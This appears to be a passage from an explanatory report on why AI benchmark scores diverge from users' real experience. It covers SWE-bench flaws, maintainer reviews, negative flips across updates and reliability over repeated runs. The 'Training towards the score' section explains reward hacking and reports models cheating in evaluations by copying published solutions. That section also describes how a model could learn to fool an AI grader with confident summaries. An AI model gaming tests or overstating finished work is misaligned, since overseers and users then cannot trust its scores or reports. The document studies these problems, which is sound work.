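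The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is a harder test made up of 240 freelance projects, including product animations, architectural plans and small video games. Each project comes with a brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The professionals took 29 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent.

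GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on one benchmark of real work and 1.7 percent on another in the same autumn. The freelance projects were longer, and many required video, audio or 3D files that agents handled badly at the time. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence of how the two tests differ than of what current models can do. Neither test requires the model to find out what a client with a vague idea wants, and the freelance benchmark leaves out projects that require discussion with the client.

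### How the mix of tasks changes the result

A user's overall result depends on how much each type of task changed and how much of it they do. If w stands for a task type's share of the workload and Δ for the change in its score, then

overall change = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. Suppose an update adds 6 points in coding and 8 in science but loses 10 in writing. The table works this out for an invented engineer and an invented copywriter.

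| Task type | Change | Engineer's share | Effect | Copywriter's share | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | +6 | 60% | +3.6 | 20% | +1.2 |
| Science | +8 | 35% | +2.8 | 10% | +0.8 |
| Writing | −10 | 5% | −0.5 | 70% | −7.0 |
| Overall | | | **+5.9** | | **−5.0** |

The engineer and the copywriter correctly report opposite results from the same model. If a vendor's benchmark had no writing tasks and the same ratio of coding to science as the engineer's work, the vendor would report a gain of 6.7 points.

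The update can do net harm even when writing is less than half of a workload. If the rest of the work is two parts coding to one part science, as it is for the copywriter, performance on it improves by about 6.7 points on average. The loss on writing cancels this gain when writing makes up 40 percent of the workload. Writing made up the same share of work-related messages in the ChatGPT study, though the point changes here are invented.

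If the vendor still offers the old version, the copywriter can avoid the loss by using it for writing and the new one for everything else. The change in writing is then zero, and she gains 2 points overall. If one annual report matters more to her than fifty quick questions, she should calculate the shares in the formula by the importance of the tasks rather than their number. Each change in the formula is also an average, which can hide losses on single tasks.

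Published scores show the same effect. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall capabilities index and also calculates scores for separate fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A firm that uses models only to write software has good reason to rank Fable 5.1 higher, despite its lower overall score.

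The results for GPT-6.2 Sol differ even more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the model scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the general index but 3 points lower on the firm's Coding Agent Index. The main cause was a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which tests how well models answer questions about code. The new model left out key facts more often. The 14-point drop is the most relevant of the three figures for a developer who mostly asks how an unfamiliar program works.

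### GPT-5.2 and its writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and called it "the smartest generally-available model in the world". OpenAI reported that the model equalled or beat professionals in 70.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 also came first in version 4.0 of the index, which averages ten benchmarks, with 51 points. Every's *Vibe Check* described the model as an incremental upgrade that excelled at following instructions and at extended tasks.

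Users began complaining about GPT-5.2's tone within a day. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) quotes Reddit users who called the model "boring", "robotic" and "too corporate". One called it a step backwards from GPT-5.1. The article warns that these users might be a vocal minority of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and says it is doubtful that anyone had used the model long enough to judge it.

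The following month, Sam Altman conceded at a developer town hall that writing was a weakness, Futurism reported. "I think we just screwed that up," he said. OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, he said, and with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He still defended those priorities.

As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the fault, so his admission is stronger evidence than a Reddit thread. But he gave no measurements, and he promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5, an older model. His remarks therefore confirm that GPT-5.2 wrote badly, but not that it wrote worse than GPT-5.1. They are also a reason not to rely on GDPval alone, because that benchmark, though built from professionals' real work, showed a very large gain for a model whose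 writing he called a failure.

Futurism asked whether improving a model's skill in one area was starting to reduce its skill in others. Altman described a less fundamental problem, a shortage of attention, which a company can correct in a later model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released several flagships later, gives his explanation some support.

### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Every's reviewers liked its prose. Parrott wrote that it had produced writing, consulting work and designs the staff wanted to keep. It drafted Every's own review in one attempt, and her colleague Dan Shipper thought she had written it. Every's summary also praised the writing in particular. But the staff found that the model tended to add text and interface elements that a task didn't need. One reviewer's design for a cosy island included a guided-breathing exercise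 he hadn't requested. Every's editor Lee wrote in *A split verdict on Fable vs Astra* that the team was split between Astra and Fable 5.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. It led a benchmark of scientific work in a terminal and a test in which human graders rate interactive 3D scenes, and it came second to Fable 5.2 in physics reasoning. It scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index. OpenAI described the new model's writing as "more direct and specific, with fewer generic takeaways and less filler".

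Every's reviewers disagreed. In the verdict that thezvi quotes, they called the model "a real step back for writing" and said that nobody on the team loved it. They found its design defaults strong but unvaried, and said it stopped too soon when they asked it to build a complete piece of software. Every had praised the previous Astra's writing two months earlier, so a general dislike of OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain the verdict. But the verdict is an overall impression and has no score to show how large the decline was.

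OpenAI and Every may have had different kinds of writing in mind. OpenAI says it trained the model to follow professional conventions in fields such as law, sales, finance and accounting. Every publishes essays and reviews. A model could get better at writing credit memos that follow a bank's template and worse at writing essays that should sound like their author. Both accounts could then be true, but this is a guess until someone gives both versions of the model the same assignments of each kind and has readers judge the results blind.

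The reviewers may also have used a different version of the model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. A team at Every receives models before release, so this could apply to Every's verdict. One user quoted by thezvi said the model refused much of his maths work at first but became good after an update. Sottiaux had an interest in discounting bad reviews, but he conceded that creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

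Other early testers described failures that benchmarks with short, clear tasks could easily miss. According to Keverenge, they complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and summaries that were hard to understand. One coding project reportedly performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Testers also praised the model for spotting problems that others had missed and for finding unconventional solutions.

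Much of the warmest praise came from people working on mathematics and other hard technical problems. One said the model had carried a maths project "over the finish line" after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Another was impressed that it could prove things Opus 5.5 could not. thezvi doesn't identify them as professional mathematicians. He thought the model could solve extremely hard problems but was very bad at working out what the user wanted. Proofs suit such a model because the problem states what the user wants and an expert can check the answer.

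Opinions of the prose did not divide neatly between writers and technical users. One programmer rated Astra equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence and worse in judgement, but "much stronger at writing clearly". Another user called its answers readable. Both may value clarity over style, or their prompts may have happened to produce better prose.

These groups are small, and none is a random sample. Every's team is 30 people at one media company, and Every did not say how many of them had tried the model. thezvi's commenters follow AI closely and chose to share an opinion, so his finding that most feedback was negative describes them rather than OpenAI's customers. Even if Every's team were a random sample of users, and all 30 had tried the model without loving it, nearly 10 percent of all users could still love it. If 10 percent did, the chance that none of 30 people would is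 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent.

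## Passing a test and doing usable work

Even when a benchmark contains the right kind of task, unacceptable work can get full marks. The best evidence comes from coding, where researchers have compared automatic test results with the judgement of the software's maintainers.

### How a coding benchmark scores an answer

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and submits its changes to the code as a patch. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the benchmark then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, all of which must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct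 fix. Tests in the second set passed before the fix and should still pass after it.

The billing developer's rounding bug could become a task like this. The first set of tests might check that an order worth 3.105 euros produces an invoice for 3.11, not 3.10. The second might check that invoices still show the right address and tax rate.

A patch can pass automatic tests and still be hard for a colleague to understand or include changes that nobody asked for. It may also leave the documentation out of date, ignore the project's conventions for naming and layout, or lack new tests of its own, which large projects often require. Automatic tests are popular anyway because they are quick and cheap.

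### What reviewers make of patches that pass

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first compared the two standards on a small scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed all of the programmers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions in full and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

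| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the two groups had similar problems, so passing was a poor guide to the rest of the work. The submissions that passed still had some value. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one acceptable, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole task.

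Four passing submissions is a very small sample. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The two projects also had unusually high standards, and METR's own staff judged the submissions.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study with better judges. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it into a project. Four maintainers, people with the authority to merge code into three of the SWE-bench Verified projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models on 95 tasks. They could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them who had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

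The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

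The adjustment has a large effect, since the gap without it was 35 points. METR's standard error treats the 68 percent human rate as exact, but that rate comes from only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true human rate were two standard errors lower, the adjusted gap would shrink but still exceed 15 points. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain than METR's standard error implies.

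Some rejections concerned style. Others were more serious, because the patch did not solve the reported problem or broke other code that the tests did not cover.

The comparison between models shows how launch scores and users' experience can diverge. On 95 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, a gain of about 9 points. But the share of patches that also satisfied the maintainers hardly rose, because on many tasks that the older model had failed, the newer one passed the tests with poor-quality code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing patches than Opus 4, but its code was better, so a maintainer would have seen a larger improvement than in the previous upgrade.

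METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The agents could not revise their patches after review, as human contributors normally do. Better instructions, such as OpenAI's request for "clean, mergeable code" in its September 2026 coding test, might also have prevented many rejections.

The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the results don't show whether the gap has since grown or shrunk. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

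### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the task never mentioned, which makes scores too low. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the original programmer had chosen, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked extra features, which also lowers scores. One task described a single problem, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.

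OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined, or 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 percent. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a valid patch on only one task. The difference may come from how each group chose its sample. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be more common, while METR's sample came from three projects and included weaker models, whose patches more often fail because they are wrong.

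Leaked answers inflate benchmark scores. The SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, and vendors train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

A leaked answer helps most when the test is faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

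Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, but an advantage of that size could look like six months of progress. Memory would not help a model with the billing developer's code, which has never been public.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had something to gain from the switch, because Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. But the evidence also counted against OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI soon stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro too.

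OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

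Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, which raises scores because an incomplete fix can pass. This was the main flaw in 9.4 percent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agent review.

The other broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or instructions that left out requirements or misled the model. If no model could pass these tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent by the engineers' count and 77 percent by the agents'. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some of them by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

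### Training towards the score

Vendors use automatic scoring in training as well as testing. In one common method, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program only runs tests, a clean two-line fix and a sprawling 200-line one get the same score when both pass, so training does not favour the clean one. If the long version passes slightly more often, perhaps because it guards against cases that the tests might include, training will favour it.

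Training can also encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Suppose a model does the work honestly in 90 percent of its attempts and passes 70 percent of those. In the other 10 percent, it looks for a published solution to copy and passes 90 percent of the time. Because copying passes more often, training makes it more common. Once the model copies in half of its attempts, its overall pass rate has risen from 72 to 80 percent, but honest successes have fallen from 63 to 35 percent of all attempts. The model now scores higher but is worse at any job that has no published solution. The same thing can happen whenever a shortcut scores higher than honest work.

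A vendor can use an AI grader to judge qualities that tests miss, such as readable code or accurate documentation. METR's 2025 study suggests that this could close much of the gap if such graders prove reliable. But training also rewards the model for exploiting the grader's mistakes. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but if the grader consistently scores a confident summary as a finished job, the model can learn to write confident summaries, which raises its score without improving its work.

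Evaluators have caught models cheating. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the original programmer's solution on the code-sharing site GitHub, and METR excluded those runs from its results. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected "many cases of the model cheating", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The copying on SWE-bench Pro is a more recent case. These cases all occurred during tests, so they don't prove that training taught the models to cheat, although training of the kind described above would reward it.

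Test scores and code quality can still improve together. Sonnet 4.5 passed slightly more tests than Opus 4 and also wrote code that maintainers liked better. METR's researchers saw agents make decent, if incomplete, progress on documentation and code style. They thought these skills might be improving as fast as the ones tests measure, but from a lower starting point.

### What happened in real projects

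A patch that needs half an hour of repairs can still save time, so the practical question is whether people get more done with AI tools. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly determined when experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers were slower with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown at 19 percent and contrasts it with controlled experiments in which AI made people 21 to 56 percent faster at isolated tasks. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

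The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and METR has had trouble repeating it. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests that developers' expectation that AI would speed them up affected which tasks entered the follow-up study. If they held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, the study would understate AI's benefit. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time a single task takes no longer measures how much they get done.

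He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that increase could have happened without AI, so the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after adopting it and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by 46 percent at the usage levels of April 2026. Their basic model gave an average gain of 42 percent over the whole period after adoption, but two methods that handle staggered adoption more strictly gave 14 and 18 percent, neither of which was statistically significant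 at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers covered 84 percent by the end, up from about 19. Some companies have gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

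METR's maintainers turned down many AI patches, whereas the company in He's study still merged 85 percent of its pull requests, down from 91. The company's models may have written better code, or its reviewers may have looked less closely. The share of changes it had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this measure misses code that works today and is hard to change next year. A developer could honestly report that AI had sped up the work while the colleague who had to check it found that the job had got worse.

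*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, to the finished product. It compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, and interactive agents write and edit it alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that the developer publishes.

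| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers who used every generation of tool, including agents that work unattended, had a cumulative gain of about 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The two are poor substitutes, because twice as much code is of limited use to a reviewer with the same number of hours. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and with output and effort both set to 1 before AI, the output of a stage is

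Y = (0.75 · X⁻³ + 0.25 · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort. If X doubles and H stays at 1, Y rises by 43 percent. One stage later the gain is down to 25 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code could raise the output of the next stage by only 59 percent. The formula assumes that AI helps only with writing code. It underestimates the effect of agents on pull requests, probably because agents also do some of the later work. The researchers call their model highly stylised, but it shows how a very large gain on the task that benchmarks measure can become a small gain in finished software.

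The same pattern appears in the app stores. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have time to discover them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

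Even the gain in code looks smaller across all programmers than among those who adopt AI tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined the work of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI raised their quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent.

The two largest gains come from studies of AI tools in general, which differ on how much new models contributed. Demirer et al. studied developers who took up Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then leveled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, which the researchers attribute to the better model. He et al. found that output grew as developers used AI more, but could not isolate the effect of any release. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, the invented release appeared to raise output as much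 as the real ones did. The evidence that AI tools increase code output is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular upgrade does, and launch scores are claims about particular upgrades.

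## Average gains, lost cases and unreliable repeats

An average score rises whenever an update gains more tasks than it loses, however many it loses. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail cancel out, so

change in tasks solved = positive flips − negative flips.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and an update changes the results like this:

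| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version succeeds | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

A vendor can announce that a model's score on a 200-task benchmark rose from 70 to 75 percent. The score would rise by the same amount whether the update fixed 10 tasks and broke none, or fixed 60 and broke 50.

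If a user has ten jobs that all worked on the old version, and each has a 120 in 140 chance of still working, the chance that all ten do is (120/140)¹⁰, or 21 percent. That leaves a 79 percent chance that at least one breaks. This assumes that losses are independent and equally likely for every task the old version got right. In practice they may cluster. If all 20 lost tasks involve tables in PDFs, most of an accountant's weekly tasks could fail, while a user who never opens a PDF would be unaffected.

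This user also sees none of the 30 gains. People tend to keep giving a model the tasks it does well and stop giving it the others. If the old version already succeeded at everything a user asks for, the new version can only do as well or worse. To notice the gains, the user would have to retry tasks the old version failed.

### Flip rates in images and language

The idea comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared the user's experience to installing improved photo software that mislabels old photos the previous version had labelled correctly. They tested two copies of the same neural network that differed only in their random starting values. Both copies scored 78.3 percent, but their results differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would cause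 new errors on 5.2 percent of the images without improving average accuracy. Even an upgrade from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused new errors on 3 percent.

Ordinary training reduces the average error but doesn't require the new model to stay correct on the images the old one got right. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight where the old model was correct. In one experiment, this cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images and raised the new model's error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Vendors can therefore avoid many negative flips, but they have to train for it.

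Researchers calculate flip rates in several ways, which makes published figures hard to compare. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all tasks, which gives 10 percent in the invented example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the old version's successes, which gives 14.3 percent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new version's failures that are negative flips. In the example, that share is 20 out of 50, so 40 percent of the failures users meet would be new to them.

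*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to updates of large language models, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2. Negative flip rates reached more than 60 percent in some cases and were higher when the average gain was small. Flips were common in dialogue summaries, partly because the test used a continuous score, which is sensitive to small changes. A slightly lower summary score is a much milder loss than a program that stops working.

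Sheng and Lu more recently measured five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each updated model failed 10 to 17 problems that the old model had solved, or about 6 to 10 percent of the set. On MBPP, which has 500 such problems, the number ranged from 17 to 40.

One negative flip came from a word problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, where each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right total of $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which counts only one weekday instead of five.

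These are small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen3, dates from April 2025. Sheng and Lu also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They needed access to the models' internal values, which vendors of closed models do not offer. Their figures show that negative flips persist when a model improves, but are a poor estimate of how often such flips occur in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

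Sheng and Lu found that when an update makes a model lose multiple-choice questions it used to get right, they tend to be ones the old model was less confident about. When they compared a lost question with a kept one on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the old model had been less confident about the lost one 74 to 84 percent of the time. On HumanEval, a coding test, the figure was 44 to 64 percent, not much better than chance. A developer therefore can't assume that coding tasks which always went smoothly before an update will still work after it.

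The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of tasks back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss, only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three HumanEval problems. Sending a task back can fix a negative flip, but it can also lose an improvement.

### Separating real flips from luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a task has an 80 percent chance of success on both versions, a single run of each will show a negative flip 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even though the success rate hasn't changed. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the models always choose the most likely next word. This makes the results reproducible but doesn't measure how often a model would succeed under the random settings people normally use.

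Running a question several times gives an estimated success rate instead of a single pass or fail. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each, and applied a test from clinical psychology that checks whether a patient's change exceeds measurement error. The test divides the change in a question's success rate by the typical error of such a change, and counts the change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96.

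Qwen3 scored 47.7 percent and Qwen2.5 scored 44.9, a gain of 2.8 points. The new model did reliably better on 306 questions (15.3 percent of the total) and reliably worse on 254 (12.7 percent). It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, so a physicist and a lawyer could have disagreed about whether the update was an improvement.

The threshold was low, however. For the Qwen models, a change of two answers in ten was enough, and a question with an even chance of success would meet that threshold by luck about half the time. But the median change among the 560 questions that met it was nine answers in ten, which luck would produce less than once in 25,000 such comparisons. So at least 280 questions, or 14 percent of the benchmark, must have really changed. If losses made up the same share of these as of all 560, about 6 percent of the benchmark were real negative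 flips.

Cacioli's check cannot show that the 254 losses were noise. Randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" often produced more than 254 losses, and the upper limit of the expected range was 299. But the swap appears to keep each question's ten answers together, so it reverses the direction of a change without making it smaller. The check therefore tests whether there were unusually many losses compared with gains.

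Single runs also miss real changes. For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared the ten-run results with one run at the most-likely-word setting. The single run missed 179 of the 425 changes that the ten-run test found. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, 83 of which the ten-run test did not confirm. These numbers are rough because the two methods used different settings and the paper's totals for the Llama update don't all agree.

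The developer with the billing code can do the same on a small scale. If the old version fixes a rounding bug in five out of five runs and the new one in two out of five, she has reason to suspect a regression, but not proof. If the versions were equally good, all three failures would fall on the new version by chance about 8 percent of the time. If the new version succeeded only once, the chance of all four failures falling on it would be 2.4 percent.

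### Success five times in a row

A job that runs every day has to work every time. If an agent prepares a sales report correctly in 90 percent of runs, the chance of five correct reports in a working week is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance of a full month of correct reports, over 20 working days, is 12 percent. The user will therefore remember an agent that scores 90 percent on a benchmark as one that gets something wrong nearly every month.

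Tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced the name pass^k for the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. More attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

Two agents with the same average score can have different pass^k scores. An agent that always succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and always fails on the rest has an average of 90 percent and a pass^5 of 90 percent. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task has the same average, but its pass^5 is 59 percent. The first agent is easier to work with because its user soon learns which tasks not to give it.

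An update can therefore raise the average and make a model less dependable. Suppose the old version always solves 70 percent of its tasks and never solves the others, while the new version has a 78 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt. The launch score rises from 70 to 78 percent, but pass^5 falls from 70 to 29 percent. Real updates are unlikely to be this extreme, but users can't rule out a smaller version of the same change if the vendor publishes only the average.

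Some independent tests now report how consistently models answer. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the firm Artificial Analysis, tests how well models interpret scientific images and runs each of its 161 tasks three times. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64 percent, which matches the share of tasks it answered correctly all three times (103). GPT-6 Astra did so on 101. The firm found that models that solved similar numbers of tasks at least once could differ greatly in how consistently they solved them.

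AA-AnalystAgent, the spreadsheet benchmark on which OpenAI reported 62.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, uses a measure called pass^5, which counts a question as passed only if all five attempts are correct. One question asks for California Medicaid's spending on medical transport, which the model has to work out from the programme's expenditure reports, according to IBTimes UK. If Astra had the same chance of success on every question, its score would mean 91 percent accuracy in a single attempt. If it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its single-attempt accuracy would be 62.5 percent. The true figure must lie between these limits, so an analyst who reads the score as single-attempt accuracy could greatly underestimate the model.

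Such results don't necessarily feed into the headline numbers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-AnalystAgent among its additional tests, outside the firm's Intelligence Index.

### Prompts that fit the old version

Some jobs break even though the new version is better at them, because the prompt was written to make up for a weakness in the old one. Suppose the billing developer's old agent tended to skip files, so she added "check every file and report anything unusual" to her prompt. The old version responded with two or three useful remarks. The new version is more thorough, so with the same prompt it reports forty trivial oddities.

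Other software may also depend on how the old version wrote its output. A script that reads "3.11 EUR" can fail when the model starts writing "€3.11", although a person would accept either. GPT-4's capitalised "Yes" in 2023 was a failure of this kind. Yan and colleagues thought companies updated their models only occasionally, despite steadily published improvements, because an update could break later processing steps. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) still cites this risk as a reason to prevent negative flips in image classifiers.

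Selection effects can also make a user's prompt do worse after an update, just as they inflate a launch score when a vendor picks the best of many results. Suppose a user tries five prompts on the old version and keeps the best, and that how well a prompt suits a particular version varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of five will be about 4.7 points above average on the old version. If none of that fit carries over, and the new version is 3 points better across all prompts, the user's prompt will do about 1.7 points worse after the update.

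Part of a good prompt's advantage will carry over to the new version, because a clear request helps any model. The user can recover the rest by trying several prompts. Comparing the versions, each with its own best prompt, shows which is better for the job, while running the old prompt on the new version shows what will happen right after the switch. A company with hundreds of prompts needs both results, because rewriting and checking them all may cost more than a small improvement is worth.

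### GPT-6.2 Sol and questions about code

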